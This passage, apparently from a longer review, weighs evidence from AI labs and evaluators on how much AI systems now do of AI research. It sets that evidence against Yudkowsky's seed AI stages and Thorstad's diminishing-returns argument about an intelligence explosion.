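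The success of these systems is therefore weak evidence about how efficient biological evolution was, since DNA has no comparable source of informed mutations. It is better evidence about what engineers can do. They can use a language model's bias, learned from human work, in place of the bias that evolution built up in genomes. The model's bias is most informative for programming and mathematics, where people have written a great deal and computers can check the results. It is likely to be less informative for problems that people have never solved or written about.

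In most of these systems, the store also stays the same size during a run. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors can improve how they use their language model, but they do not change its weights. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because training a model takes so much computation. AlphaEvolve slightly reduced the computation needed to train Gemini, and Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve's searches discover. Lehman and colleagues had already done this on a small scale by training their model on its own successful edits.

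## How far AI now improves AI, measured against the seed AI idea

AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Gemini, and so helped build a model that may be better at finding such savings. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper on seed AI offers a way to judge how far such a loop has closed. It divides any process of improvement into an improver and the "content base" that it improves.

In a *weakly self-improving process*, the improver stays roughly the same while the improvements it accumulates make one another more useful. Human evolution is one of Yudkowsky's examples. Natural selection worked as it always had, but each adaptation for language or intelligence made further ones more valuable. Human culture is another, because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, while the brains that acquire it hardly change. In a *strongly self-improving process*, the improvements make the improver itself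 more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no natural example of this.

Speed alone does not show whether an AI is strongly self-improving. Culture grew exponentially while brains stayed the same, and a strongly self-improving AI could start very slowly, because a weak mind finds few useful changes. Faster AI research is therefore evidence of strong self-improvement only if AI is causing the speedup.

Yudkowsky also listed four stages in the division of work between an AI and its programmers.

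| Stage | What the AI does | What the programmers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes code run faster without changing its design | Everything else |
| 2 | Improves a few components, too little to speed up the project | Nearly all the work |
| 3 | Does a significant share of the work | Supply nearly all the creativity behind overall progress |
| 4 | Makes the same kinds of improvement as people | Make better ones, or more of them |

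He left later stages off the list because the field treated them as taboo, but he went on to name them. The AI would match its programmers, then surpass them, and eventually progress would continue without them. Whether it gets that far depends on what he called the ladder question, which is whether reaching one stage reveals enough new improvements to reach the next.

### How much of the work AI does

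Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, directly estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded that contribution on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but Claude at least collaborated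 in over 90% of it.

The underlying change may be more gradual than the jump from 1% to 26% suggests. A task counts only once Claude leads it, so a modest improvement can push many tasks past that threshold at once. The grader is also a version of the model it grades. And we cannot tell from the percentage which tasks hold up progress. If the other 74% include deciding what to train next, research may still be limited by how fast people make that decision.

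Counts of code are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) cites Anthropic's securities filing as reporting that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But a model may write ten lines where a person would have written one, and research also involves choosing experiments and understanding their results.

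Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the amount of code written to estimate the change in research output. He started with Anthropic's earlier figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about each line's usefulness.

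In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they expect an agent to manage, so 46% is probably higher than the success rate on all tasks of that length. This selection can also hide progress, because people hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

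METR avoids this problem by setting the tasks itself. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

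These are tasks whose answers can be checked, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's other tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the group gave six models real tasks from its staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

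### Whether progress has sped up

AI could do much of the work without making progress faster, for example if it mostly did tasks that were not bottlenecks. METR investigated this at Anthropic by interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data over eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

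METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast under other reasonable methods of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

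METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace of progress has doubled and the contributions are additive, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. The 80% figure matters most for Yudkowsky's distinction and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

Even Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

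Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability as its training compute multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour.

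Because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain, Cotra assumes that discovery has become two to three times as fast, which takes about four to nine times the labour. She raises the labour estimate to about ten times because several months of AI-accelerated progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. This is consistent with her estimate but adds little support, because METR (2026) warned in an earlier review of a staff survey at the company that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

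*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

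A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He meant AI that helps to build its successors. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because if ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without extra help, and AI could be contributing a great deal just by keeping the rate steady. An index that rises at a constant rate is also consistent with AI contributing little. Kavukcuoglu was giving his judgment in an interview and offered no measurement.

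Benchmarks may also exaggerate a speed-up in research ability, because laboratories train their models hardest on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in an earlier period on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, which allows models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. However, that measure covered too little time to rule out acceleration.

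### Which stage this is

Most of this evidence fits Yudkowsky's third stage. AI does a significant share of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and at Anthropic it has probably sped up the work overall. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Some of the work has reached the fourth stage, where people and AI make the same kinds of improvement but people are better at it. One Anthropic experiment compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is only modestly creative, since somebody had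 already chosen the problem.

At Anthropic, people and models now work together to improve AI, and the models get better as a result of that work. If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, the process partly meets Yudkowsky's definition of "strongly self-improving". The people involved stay much the same, as in his account of culture.

### The route that led here

Yudkowsky expected people to design a crude but complete mind that would then learn to understand and revise its own parts. Engineers instead wrote the structure of a network and a training method, and gradient descent found the weights, forming internal parts that nobody had planned. The resulting models now write code, run experiments and propose changes to training, but they work mostly on their successors. Using a better training method requires another training run, which makes the loop slower and more expensive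 than the direct self-revision he expected.

He had a separate scale for how well an AI understands its own design. At the third level, the AI can connect simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones. Current models do this with training code. At the fourth level, the AI can trace its understanding of intelligence through its own thinking to its source code and stored data. Current models can't do this, because neither they nor their makers can fully explain the weights.

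Jurvetson feared that a system nobody understands could be improved only by more blind search, but this turned out to be less of an obstacle than he thought. The weights are hard to read, but people wrote the program that produces them, and it is fairly short. A model can improve that program because doing so doesn't require understanding the weights, much as a doctor can improve children's nutrition without knowing how brains work.

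Several of Yudkowsky's predictions have held up. He wrote that recursive self-improvement would be "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and models began to speed up AI research only after they had become broadly capable by other means. He expected a young AI to start by improving small parts of itself, using clear measures of success supplied by programmers, which is how AlphaEvolve worked on Gemini. He also thought an AI might surpass people at programming before it matched them in general, and saw no reason to expect its mix of abilities to resemble a human's. However, he wanted programmers to give it a special sense for code, comparable to sight, and models learned to program without one, by training on code that people had written.

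His diagnosis of the field has held up less well. He blamed AI's failures on the search for a single principle, and thought neural networks could be trained on many separate problems without ever amounting to a general mind. "Genericity is not the same as generality," he wrote. One generic method, applied at enormous scale, has since produced systems that write software, prove theorems and discuss philosophy. He also asked why anyone building an AI would rely on "unintelligent design-and-test", but these systems were built mostly by gradient descent, which involves no understanding of what is being built.

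His view of intelligence may still be right. A trained network could contain many specialised parts that depend on one another, as he said a mind must. But the evidence undercuts the further claim that designers have to plan those parts. He expected design to beat evolution mainly because designers have foresight. Engineers applied their foresight to a training method, some hardware and the choice of data, and left the mind's internal organisation to optimisation.

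This outcome fits Baum's view that people could not write the program of a mind by hand. It fits less well with his view that evolution had done most of the computation and that learning within a lifetime added little. A language model starts from random weights and a short training program, with nothing resembling a genome's accumulated instructions, and learns almost everything it can do. Its reliance on human writing weakens this objection, but Baum's forecast was still wrong. He expected engineers to need a separate clever idea for each of many modules, or at least to divide the problem into concepts for a computer to learn one by one, and they did not have to do either.

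### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a loop can keep accelerating. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the long period of accelerating growth that this view says will follow.

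Some advocates of seed AI describe growth that is faster than exponential. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling takes 7.5 months and each later one takes roughly 60% as long as the one before, so intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Against this, Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period,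 so the industry had to put in far more money and labour to keep up that pace.

He adds that rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, when the world's population was growing ever faster, a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

The chip example is weaker evidence against the seed AI idea than it looks. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity over 43 years means that each doubling of chip density took about 14% more research than the one before. The industry had to hire and spend more to keep up, because better chips made chip researchers only a little more productive. AI research is different because AI can do the research itself. If each doubling of chip density had raised researchers' output by more than 14%, chips would have improved faster and faster, even with diminishing returns.

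Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes twice as much research as the last, and the first doubling takes a year. How long the second takes depends on how much the improved AI speeds up research.

| Effect of each doubling on the rate of research | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| Rises 3 times | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 |
| Rises 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Rises 1.7 times | 12, 14, 16, 18 |

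The bottom row shows what happens to the top one if labour triples but the computing power for experiments stays fixed and matters as much as labour. The rate of research then rises only by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three, and a loop that would have accelerated slows down. Diminishing returns are the same in all three rows, so Thorstad's evidence for them cannot by itself settle whether the loop accelerates. Defenders of an intelligence explosion still need evidence that AI adds enough research effort to overcome diminishing returns.

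In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what the finding at Anthropic adds to our understanding of the loop, which he splits into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Labour has grown faster than he expected. Progress has also roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which contradicts economists who hold that the slower-growing input always determines the rate of progress. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only by training at larger scales. The third link looks only slightly stronger to him than before. He concludes that the loop "still could go either way".

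Others draw a bolder conclusion from the same evidence. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, even after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

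One year of roughly doubled progress is a real problem for the view that AI cannot speed up its own development. It is less of a problem for Thorstad, who doubts that growth will be sustained over several orders of magnitude. His population example shows why extrapolating from a single year is risky, and some of the speed-ups in METR's figures are so small that there may be little to extrapolate. The practical stakes do not depend entirely on who is right about the long run. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerated again.
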